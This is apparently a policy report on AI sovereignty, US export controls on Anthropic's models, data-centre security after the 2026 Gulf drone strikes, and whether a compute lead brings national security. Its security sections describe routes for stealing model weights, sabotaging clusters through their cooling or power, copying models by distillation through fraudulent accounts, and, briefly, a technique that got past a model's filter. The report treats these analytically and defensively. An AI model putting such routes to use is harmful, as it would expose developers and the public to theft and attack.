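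The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. The partners were major American firms and government agencies, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Fable remained unavailable.

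On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in exchange to search for security weaknesses itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. The last promise gives Washington a somewhat better view of what users do with the models, which is a mild form of the panopticon effect.

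Fable returned worldwide on July 1 with a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Mythos at first returned only for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic discussed its foreign partners with the government. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that Commerce could withdraw access again when it saw fit.

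### How allies reacted

Within two days, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that this was what could happen with "overreliance on certain models", as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported. France's prime minister, Sebastien Lecornu, said that his country "must have its own tools". At a G7 summit, President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but thought it good that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) adds that he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

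G7 leaders discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models. They reached no agreement at the summit, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, later told Axios that he wanted partners to help set such controls rather than have something "imposed" on them.

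Macron also argued that the order was bad for American business because nobody would buy AI that Washington might shut off at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Competitors evidently agreed. According to Lawfare, the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and marketed it by promising access without borders. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

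The prospect of losing customers may well discourage another order like this one, but it did not prevent the first. In the same month, OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of the government's concerns. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have given the government a right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. They expect such interventions to continue, which seems more likely than not, even if the next one exempts allies.

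Few allies tried to leave the American system altogether. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, in the second half of June. European alternatives to American cloud services also cost up to 40% more, according to an executive at the French consultancy Capgemini cited in Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026).

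### What domestic capacity would have changed

Clubic reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Japan and India, in sectors such as energy, water and health. (Axios describes the access for 150 organisations as promised.) More chips in those countries would not have kept Mythos running, because Anthropic held the weights. Even US citizens lost the models, although the United States had nearly three-quarters of the world's compute. A local data centre would have helped only customers who had another model ready to run on it.

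Satellite navigation raised the same fear earlier. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe funded Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Satellites were the domestic capacity that mattered, because a country that made all its own receivers would still have depended on Washington for the signal.

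Woodward and Rogoyski think satellite navigation is a close parallel to AI, because even friendly governments built substitutes when they could not fully trust American assurances. But a navigation satellite stays useful for years after launch, while a country that built its own frontier model would have to start on the next one almost immediately or fall behind again.

In a third case, domestic AI hardware would have made no difference. The Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged the disconnection but said it had never suspended its services to the court itself, and it is unclear from public accounts who decided to disconnect him. Khan needed an email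 provider less exposed to American sanctions, which would cost much less than a data center full of AI chips.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Khan's case depended on who ran the service, which also matters for the data centres that governments call sovereign. Richardson and colleagues tried to find out how many of these centres are operated by foreign companies. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity, used ordinary searches where that returned nothing clear, and checked the results by hand. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with investments of $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Because the computing power of most projects is unpublished,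 they used investment as a rough substitute.

American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these tended to be large and made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, American companies' share of the value was 56%. Projects run by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, most of it inside China. Projects with a confirmed domestic operator made up only 11% of the value, a small share given how many governments justify these projects on grounds of sovereignty.

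Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the value in the survey. If American companies run none of that, their share is 48%, but if they run the same proportion of it as of the rest, their share is 75%. The data also cover China poorly and end in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the government-backed projects that CNAS has since counted.

Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's compute American law might reach. They take another firm's figure of 54% for the share of capacity on American soil and add 48% of the remainder, which gives 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This is probably too high, because it assumes that American companies operate 48% of all compute outside the United States, a total that includes China, where they operate very little. Even if the true share is much lower, the American government would still have more potential influence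 over other countries' data centres than any other government has.

### What each kind of control costs

Woodward and Rogoyski ask what a state controls, what that costs and which threat it removes, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition. The table gives their rough estimates for countries without a frontier developer, plus a last row based on their discussion of frontier training.

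| What the country controls | Rough cost | Threat it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Inference: its own machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and vital services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Another state withdraws a model |
| Data: legal authority over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreigners see sensitive data |
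| Tuned models: open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | The global market neglects local needs |
| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country cannot judge or use what it buys |
| Frontier training | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Foreign developers decide who gets the newest abilities |

The measure in the first row offers the most protection against a cut-off for the money. It works best with open-weight models, because a foreign government might still order the supplier of a licensed model to stop supporting it. The estimate for data looks too low. A national privacy law does not cancel an American court order to an American cloud company, so a country that fears such an order also has to pay for a non-American operator. Tuning a model for a national language is useful, but it addresses neglect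 by the market rather than a hostile act, so a government should not count it as a security measure.

Training a frontier model is beyond the means of nearly every country. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend it will pass a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs between $3 billion and $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a determined country can build something like last year's model quite cheaply, but by then the leaders have better ones. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

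Britain has chosen the cheaper kinds of control. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British firms is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard draws about 5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a frontier cluster uses. These measures did not keep Fable available to British users in June, but they could give ministries another model to run next time, if they have practised switching.

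This protection requires only a small inference cluster, which weakens the argument against limits on AI. A cap on frontier training would not affect such a cluster, and most countries could not reach the cap anyway. A complete moratorium on data centres would do real damage in a country that does not yet have a cluster, but lawmakers could avoid this by exempting small public facilities.

Limits on release are harder to reconcile with other countries' security. The June order was both a limit on AI and the cut-off that America's allies feared. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments publish their criteria for restricting a model and keep access open for allied cyber defenders. Either step would have made the order less alarming abroad while still letting the US government take a dangerous model off general sale.

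### Whether an open-weight fallback is good enough

Another state can't cut off a country's stored open-weight model, but that model may be worse than the one it replaces. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3, on hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

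In the other test, models had to get through a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

The testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer gives up by switching to Kimi K3. The tests also measured attack, while a defender usually needs only to find and understand a flaw to repair it. Anthropic checked the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that the older Kimi K2.7 could identify them all. Those flaws were fairly simple, however, so this is weak evidence that it could find the subtle ones that made Mythos valuable.

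Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model, but that a trailing model is "a floor, not parity". That seems right. A power company with Kimi K3 would be far better off than one with no model, but worse off than one with Mythos if its attackers had a model as good as Mythos. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. A poor country would almost certainly gain more security by fixing these than by training a model.

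Countries may also lose access to new open-weight models. The best ones come from China, whose government could restrict future releases. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft and Nvidia jointly defended open weights. The strongest Western open-weight model that month was Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, but Atlantic Council judged that it still trailed the leading Chinese models. Governments can keep today's models by storing the weights, but they also need the computing capacity to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its Kimi K3 model.

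### Whether the spending deepens dependence

Those chips will probably be American-designed. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU details. Heavy spending on sovereign AI may therefore move a country's dependence to another layer, as CNAS warned, and also deepen it.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies that sell "sovereign AI" with the oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, now Saudi Arabia's national oil company but then American, presented itself as a partner in building the Saudi state, which helped it secure the monarchy's support and access to the country's oil. Nvidia also speaks of partnership, and it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Skills and software built around one company's products make it costly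 to change supplier later.

The history of oil also shows that formal ownership may bring little control. New contracts in the 1970s appeared to favour producing countries, but governments that could not scrutinise the companies' operations had little more than token authority. A ministry that owned a data centre but could not run it without the supplier's engineers would be in much the same position.

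The comparison is less useful for judging a cut-off. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to obtain a resource from the host country, whereas AI companies say they are supplying one. A government that nationalised its oil industry still had the oil, but one that seized a data centre would have chips that lose value every year and no way to make better ones, so it could not end its dependence in the same way.

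On the other hand, owning chips gives a country time. If a foreign government withdraws a model that people use over the internet, they lose access within hours. If it stops chip deliveries, a country with its own operators and stored open-weight models can continue for several years, with gradually worse equipment. A country that switches from using foreign models over the internet to running models itself may pay Nvidia much more and still be considerably harder to coerce.

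The objection is stronger against the largest projects. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its dealings with China to secure American cooperation, including a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. A halt to chip deliveries would now threaten far more investment than if the country had built only a small cluster for ministries and hospitals, which gives Washington more influence over Emirati policy.

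## Protection of data centres and models from attack and theft

Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. The attack strengthened an older argument for building AI compute at home, which is that a government can more easily defend facilities on its own territory and its regulators can vet the people who run them. Some add that limits on building at home push data centres into more dangerous countries.

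### The case for home soil

CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while American companies supply less powerful compute to everyone else. That way the government could find and secure the most important new capabilities early. CNAS also worries that undemocratic countries with cheap energy and quick permits could build more compute than the United States, where permits are slow and power is short. The argument is mostly about control and the American lead in compute. It does not require all frontier training to happen on American soil, since CNAS wants Britain and Australia to help make up for American shortages.

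Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a project that Google's charitable arm helps to fund, concentrates on the dangers abroad. Spies might steal from a facility or sabotage it. The host government might use its own laws to demand data, or exploit American dependence on the site during a dispute. An enemy might also bomb it, and no agreement with the host can rule that out. Brookings asks which machines and which work can go to which countries, and on what conditions, and does not conclude that frontier data centres must stay at home.

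In principle, a government can vet data centres more easily at home. Lawfare notes that American regulators could set minimum standards for building access, staff screening and hardware checks, whereas they have fewer tools abroad. But this helps only if they set such standards. A data centre in Virginia with unscreened contractors is not obviously safer from spies than a well-run one in Malaysia.

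### The strikes on the Gulf

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

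AWS groups its data centres into zones, at least three to a region, so that other sites can take over if one fails. The Associated Press article *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other. That distance is enough to protect against a fire or a power cut but not a war, and the Iranian strikes took down two of the three Emirati zones together. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the services disrupted.

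At first, the Associated Press called the disruption localised and limited, and AWS said recovery was progressing. In April, however, a second zone in Bahrain failed and took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that on September 15 AWS admitted it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. More than six months after the attack, over 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored five at each, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

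Customers moved data out of the region, but most of the companies building data centres there stayed. AWS helped its customers move to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and most had done so before the losses became permanent. The UAE, which is normally strict about keeping data in the country, let some organisations send theirs abroad. Work continued on Gulf projects worth more than $100 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Oracle is opening more sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but an executive quoted in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) was reluctant to say where they all were. OpenAI, which had agreed to be the first tenant of Abu Dhabi's planned five-gigawatt campus, still hadn't signed a lease when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

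The strikes are good evidence that an American company's data centre is safer in Ohio than in Abu Dhabi, but they are also evidence against an Emirati bank relying on domestic capacity. The AWS sites were domestic capacity for such a bank, and the customers who permanently lost data were those who had no copy anywhere else. Distance from the war mattered, and a country near a likely enemy may be unable to get that distance by building at home. South Korea, for example, has no domestic site outside the range of North Korean missiles.

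Small countries may therefore need a copy of their data abroad as well as machines at home. Since 2019 Estonia has kept its most important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission, an arrangement called a "digital embassy". No Gulf state has one yet. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) quotes an adviser who thinks a digital embassy is a lot to ask of a host, which must accept sensitive work on its territory that it cannot see.

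The case is limited as evidence about AI because these were ordinary cloud facilities, not frontier training clusters, and nobody has reported that Iran destroyed or captured a frontier model. American ownership may also have made them targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck the Bahrain site because it supplied intelligence to the US military. The military does use AWS, but it has not disclosed whether the attack affected its work. But local ownership might not have helped much, since the Guards' later list of 18 possible targets included G42, an Emirati company.

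### Whether limits at home push building abroad

If the Gulf is dangerous, an American limit that sent data centres there would make them less secure. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counts 173 new American data-centre moratoriums in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025. In July, New York adopted a one-year halt on the largest new data centres, and in August, Texas announced a pause until the state had audited existing ones. *Data center diaspora* (Sunnucks) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay as many as 45% of planned American data centres.

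It is hard to find a project that moved abroad because of limits at home. Google announced a $15 billion plan for Malaysia the day after the November elections, but companies rarely prepare an investment of that size overnight, so the results can hardly have caused it, though earlier opposition may have contributed. Anthropic told investors that it was looking abroad to "reduce concentration risks", which is a reason to spread out regardless of the law at home. The New Republic suggests that the industry can partly escape American anger by building in Latin America, but its main examples, such as a Google data centre in Uruguay announced in 2024, came before the limits in New York and Texas. Transformer was blaming regulation and scarce energy for American projects in the Gulf well before the moratoriums of 2026.

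Companies also build abroad for reasons unrelated to American limits. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out that some governments require their citizens' data to stay in the country, and that users get faster answers from machines nearby. A company that meets a local ban can usually go somewhere closer than Malaysia. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that city and county bans may push construction into the next county. One consultant Sunnucks interviewed expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power plants before leaving the country.

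A national moratorium would close off most of those options, so the premise is more plausible in that case. Even then, chips, power and money would limit how much could move.

The American government has most control over chips in the places that worry it most, so large numbers of frontier chips will end up within range of Iran only if it allows them to. American companies formally need a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. But according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Commerce Department enforces this only for certain groups of countries, and for companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Finland is outside those groups. Exports to Saudi Arabia need a licence, which the American government can revoke. In the UAE, the government and a list of approved companies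 have been able to buy chips without a licence since July 2026, but G42 and its subsidiary Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027 or apply again.

Data centre capacity abroad, including what is planned, is also small compared with American plans. The Middle East has about one gigawatt of data centres, with 2.2 more under construction and another 12 in planning. Sunnucks cites a count of 633 gigawatts of proposed AI capacity in the United States, of which 26%, or about 165 gigawatts, is in states where the incoming governor plans a halt. That is more than ten times everything the Middle East has or plans. Developers will never build many of those American projects, so the gap is narrower than these figures suggest, but the Gulf still couldn't host them all.

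Money is less of an obstacle because Gulf governments are eager to invest, but each gigawatt costs at least $50 billion, and the war has raised insurance costs and made some companies' boards cautious. Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions* puts American construction this year at roughly $750 billion, and Google's entire Malaysian plan equals about 2% of that.

President Trump wants to stop such moves. On November 20, 2026, he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, because otherwise "China will take all of them", according to the Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) adds that he mentioned a planned site in Finland. He gave no details and had not told his officials, and only Congress can impose a tax. But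 the threat weakens the argument that relocation makes limits futile, since a government that can restrict building at home can also restrict its companies' building abroad.

A ban on construction applies only within the United States unless it is accompanied by something like the export ban in the Sanders bill. A cap on training could apply to American companies wherever they train, because countries may regulate their own nationals abroad. A company could not then escape the cap by moving a training run to Malaysia. Foreign competitors could still exceed it, but that is a separate problem from American companies moving their training abroad.

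### Large clusters as targets

Concentrating compute at home carries its own danger, because a one-gigawatt AI campus puts at least $50 billion of equipment in one place. Brookings notes that a saboteur can take a large cluster offline without reaching the chips, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators. Defense.info argues that the weakness Iran exploited in the Gulf exists in more concentrated form in the United States, a few miles from the Pentagon.

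AI campuses are generally bigger than the AWS sites that Iran hit, which makes them easier to find and strike. AWS's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. The United States has far better air defences than Bahrain and no hostile neighbour, so a foreign air attack on Virginia is very unlikely outside a major war. Sabotage by people already in the country is a more realistic worry. AlterNet describes a WIRED investigation of more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports in which American security agencies treat anti-technology activists as an emerging threat. These reports record officials' fears and don't measure how often attacks happen. Rival states also have a motive for sabotage, and some strategists openly discuss sabotaging a competitor's cluster before it produces a decisive advantage.

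Owners can reduce the danger. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost between $5 million and $20 million per site, and advanced security can add up to 5% to construction costs. Jamming equipment and nets stop some drones. Underground halls and air defences cost much more. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the fence. Spare parts shorten an outage. Dispersing facilities limits what a single strike can destroy, which is why the UAE is considering spreading its five-gigawatt campus across the country.

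Inference is easier to spread across many sites than training, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Frontier training therefore has the greatest need for large, exposed sites. A cap on the largest training runs may have other faults, but it would reduce the need for such sites and so would not leave a country more exposed to bombing.

### Stealing a model

Bombing a data centre destroys compute that the owner can eventually replace. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the product of the whole training run, perhaps without the owner noticing. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, names China and Russia as likely attackers.

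A model's weights take up little space. At one byte per parameter, the weights of the South Korean model A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, would take up about 519 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief might enter the building, but could also steal the weights without going near the data centre, by breaking into the company's network from another continent, bribing or threatening an employee, or tampering with hardware before delivery.

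The standard scale for protection against such theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
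| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the best intelligence services on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching level 5 would take years and require help from national security agencies. Companies publish little that would let outsiders place them on the scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop states that targeted the company specifically, which puts its security at that time roughly below level 4. It may have improved since. But people who argue for racing China assume that these models matter enormously to Beijing, and if so, level 5 is the relevant test.

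Weights can end up abroad even when a model is trained at home, because a company that serves foreign customers from foreign data centres has to put a copy of the weights in each one. A frontier model trained in Texas may be exposed to hackers, employees and police in a dozen countries. CNAS's division between frontier training at home and weaker compute abroad protects the weights only if the best models also run solely at home or in equally secure places.

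### Copying a model through its answers

In unauthorised distillation, a developer copies the abilities of a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. The developer sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The copy is usually not as good as the original, but making it costs far less than developing the same abilities independently.

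DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed about equally well. CNAS says people widely believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through either distillation or informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties, though this is only a suspicion. In February 2026 Anthropic made the more specific accusation that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its models. Although Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this accusation, it does have the account records.

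The location of the data centre does not affect this method, because the model's owner sends the answers to whoever is copying the model. A fully American facility with perfect physical security would be as exposed to it as one in Dubai if both sold access to the same model.

### What better protection would add

RAND's main recommendations against theft mostly concern how a company works rather than where it is. RAND advises developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, screen those people and hire outsiders to attempt a break-in. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the system. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy 519 gigabytes in about seven minutes. Capping outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second would stretch that to nearly five days and give the security team a much better chance of noticing. Such a cap is practical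 for a training cluster but would cause problems for a site that serves millions of users.

Some of these measures work better in domestic data centres. A government can vet its own citizens more thoroughly, share secret intelligence about attackers and station its own experts on site. It can do most of this in a close ally's data centres too. None of these measures requires the country to have more compute. They do take time and the attention of scarce engineers, and some advocates of pacing want AI development to slow down partly so that companies can catch up on security.

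Companies can guard against distillation by checking who their customers are, limiting how much each one can ask and looking for suspicious patterns of questions. Determined copiers open new accounts, so these measures make distillation harder but don't stop it. Restricting access works better. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations, it left would-be copiers far fewer accounts to hide among. The limit protected Anthropic's lead in model capability as well as the public.

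## Whether a compute lead makes a country more secure

Protecting a compute lead makes sense on security grounds only if the lead reduces what hostile states can do to the country. That depends on several steps, which politicians tend to leave out when they argue that chips bring security. More compute has to produce better models, or at least more running copies of them. Soldiers, spies or the people who maintain important software then have to use those models. Finally, the country has to still be more secure after its rivals react.

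### From more compute to better models

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues for an American lead over China in AI. It says a developer with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments, which is how researchers find better algorithms. This advantage should compound as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic wants the US government to tighten export controls, stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries, and punish unauthorised distillation. These steps would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic thinks they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability by 2028.

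So far, the American lead in compute has produced a much smaller lead in models. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Yet CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, so it narrowed while the American share of the world's compute was rising. The true gap between the countries may be even smaller, because Chinese labs seem to be keeping some of their best models private.

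Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation for the narrow gap. This is plausible, since smuggling may account for a third of China's compute. But if copying keeps China close, building more data centres in the United States will not widen the gap. Better algorithms also help a country that is behind. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* suggests that Z.ai's next model improved at coding and security without another large run of pretraining, the long first stage of training.

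### Running more copies

A country that cannot stay far ahead in model quality might still benefit from running more copies of its models. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, argued this in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones on standard tests that year but thought this would matter less than people feared. American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so China could match those training runs with its smaller total. It would then have less compute left for experiments, for a variety of competing labs and for serving users.

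Heim compared each running copy of an AI model to a remote employee. A country with ten times the compute could employ ten times as many, in drug research, logistics or AI development, which would strengthen its economy. This is a better argument for compute than one based on test scores, because it doesn't depend on keeping an algorithm secret.

It assumes that a copy needs about the same compute in both countries. On short hacking tasks that both models reliably solved, AISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Prices include profit margins and are only a rough guide to the compute used. But if even part of that difference reflects efficiency, China can run many more useful copies than its stock of chips suggests.

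The extra copies also help only if somebody acts on what they produce. An intelligence agency that could translate ten times as many intercepted messages would gain little if its analysts had no time to read them. Heim himself says the benefit depends on Americans using their compute well, and Anthropic concedes that China could overcome having worse models by adopting AI faster.

### Factories, energy and adoption

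China's government aims to spread AI through its economy, with targets of 70% penetration for AI agents, applications and devices by 2027 and 90% by 2029, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. The targets are too vague to measure, but they show that Beijing thinks it can win in AI adoption.

Rhodium, a research firm that studies China's economy, criticises the belief in Washington that America can "lock in" a lead through chips, cloud computing and frontier models. Its analysts think this belief rests only on the areas where America is strongest. They divide the technology into eight layers, from raw materials and energy to devices and applications, and score each side's market share from 0 to 4. China dominates the critical raw materials, magnets and batteries used in robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, so it could delay production of the machines through which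 AI acts on the physical world. Outside China, electricity is already the main constraint on new data centres.

The critique is especially strong for military uses. Anthropic says that China's armed forces have bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government can field a new AI capability in weeks. A few weeks may be enough for software that looks for weaknesses in a network. But a swarm also needs vehicles, and a country with a better model and fewer factories could still field the smaller swarm.

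Rhodium agrees that export controls have kept China's total compute well below America's, and it sees China's dependence on foreign markets as a weakness. But it regards America's position as largely a joint one with its allies, and recommends pooling production and demand with them. That would be harder if Washington expected them to trade their sovereignty for access to American technology.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how shortages of other inputs could limit a compute lead. In its model of national AI capacity, growth in one input, such as chips, creates demand for others, such as water, electricity and skilled workers. These inputs take different amounts of time to expand, so a country can have plenty of chips but too little electricity to run them. The model is a diagram of causes without numerical estimates. It can help planners find the next bottleneck, but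 it isn't evidence that more compute brings more national power, because it assumes that power depends on total compute.

### The head start from Mythos Preview

The best evidence that a lead can improve security comes from software repair. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the model that the U.S. government blocked in June. Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic gave about 50 partners in Project Glasswing early access to it.

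Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed account. In 2025 it fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, and Mozilla fixed all 271 in one release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

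An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection, and Mozilla generally doesn't check whether each bug would work in a real attack, so these figures don't mean that Mozilla closed 180 ways to take over a computer. Some of the credit also belongs to work done before the new model. Mozilla had already used Opus 4.6, a public model, to find serious bugs, and had built software that let a model test suspected bugs and discard the false ones. Monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 before April. Even so, this is a large and concrete improvement in a browser used all over the world.

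Other partners reported similar results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write the patches.

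Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, Anthropic had reported less than a tenth to maintainers, and the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Claude rated 91.5% of a sample as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity's employer sells information about vulnerabilities and may prefer its own methods, but his counts come from Anthropic's records. The total number of fixes is low partly because of how they were recorded, since Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. The ledger also seems to leave out most of what partners repaired in their own products.

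The ledger has recorded about 40 fixes a month so far. At that rate, maintainers would need more than four years to deal with the 2,096 other flaws that Anthropic had already reported. The rate will probably rise, but this estimate suggests that even the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for might not be long enough. Paying maintainers would help now. More data centres would do little to speed this work up unless models can take over checking and repairing flaws as well as finding them.

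### How long the head start lasted

Other American companies caught up quickly. Less than a month after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that anyone could use the OpenAI model. A newer version of Mythos Preview then moved ahead again, succeeding in six of ten attempts in AISI's testing.

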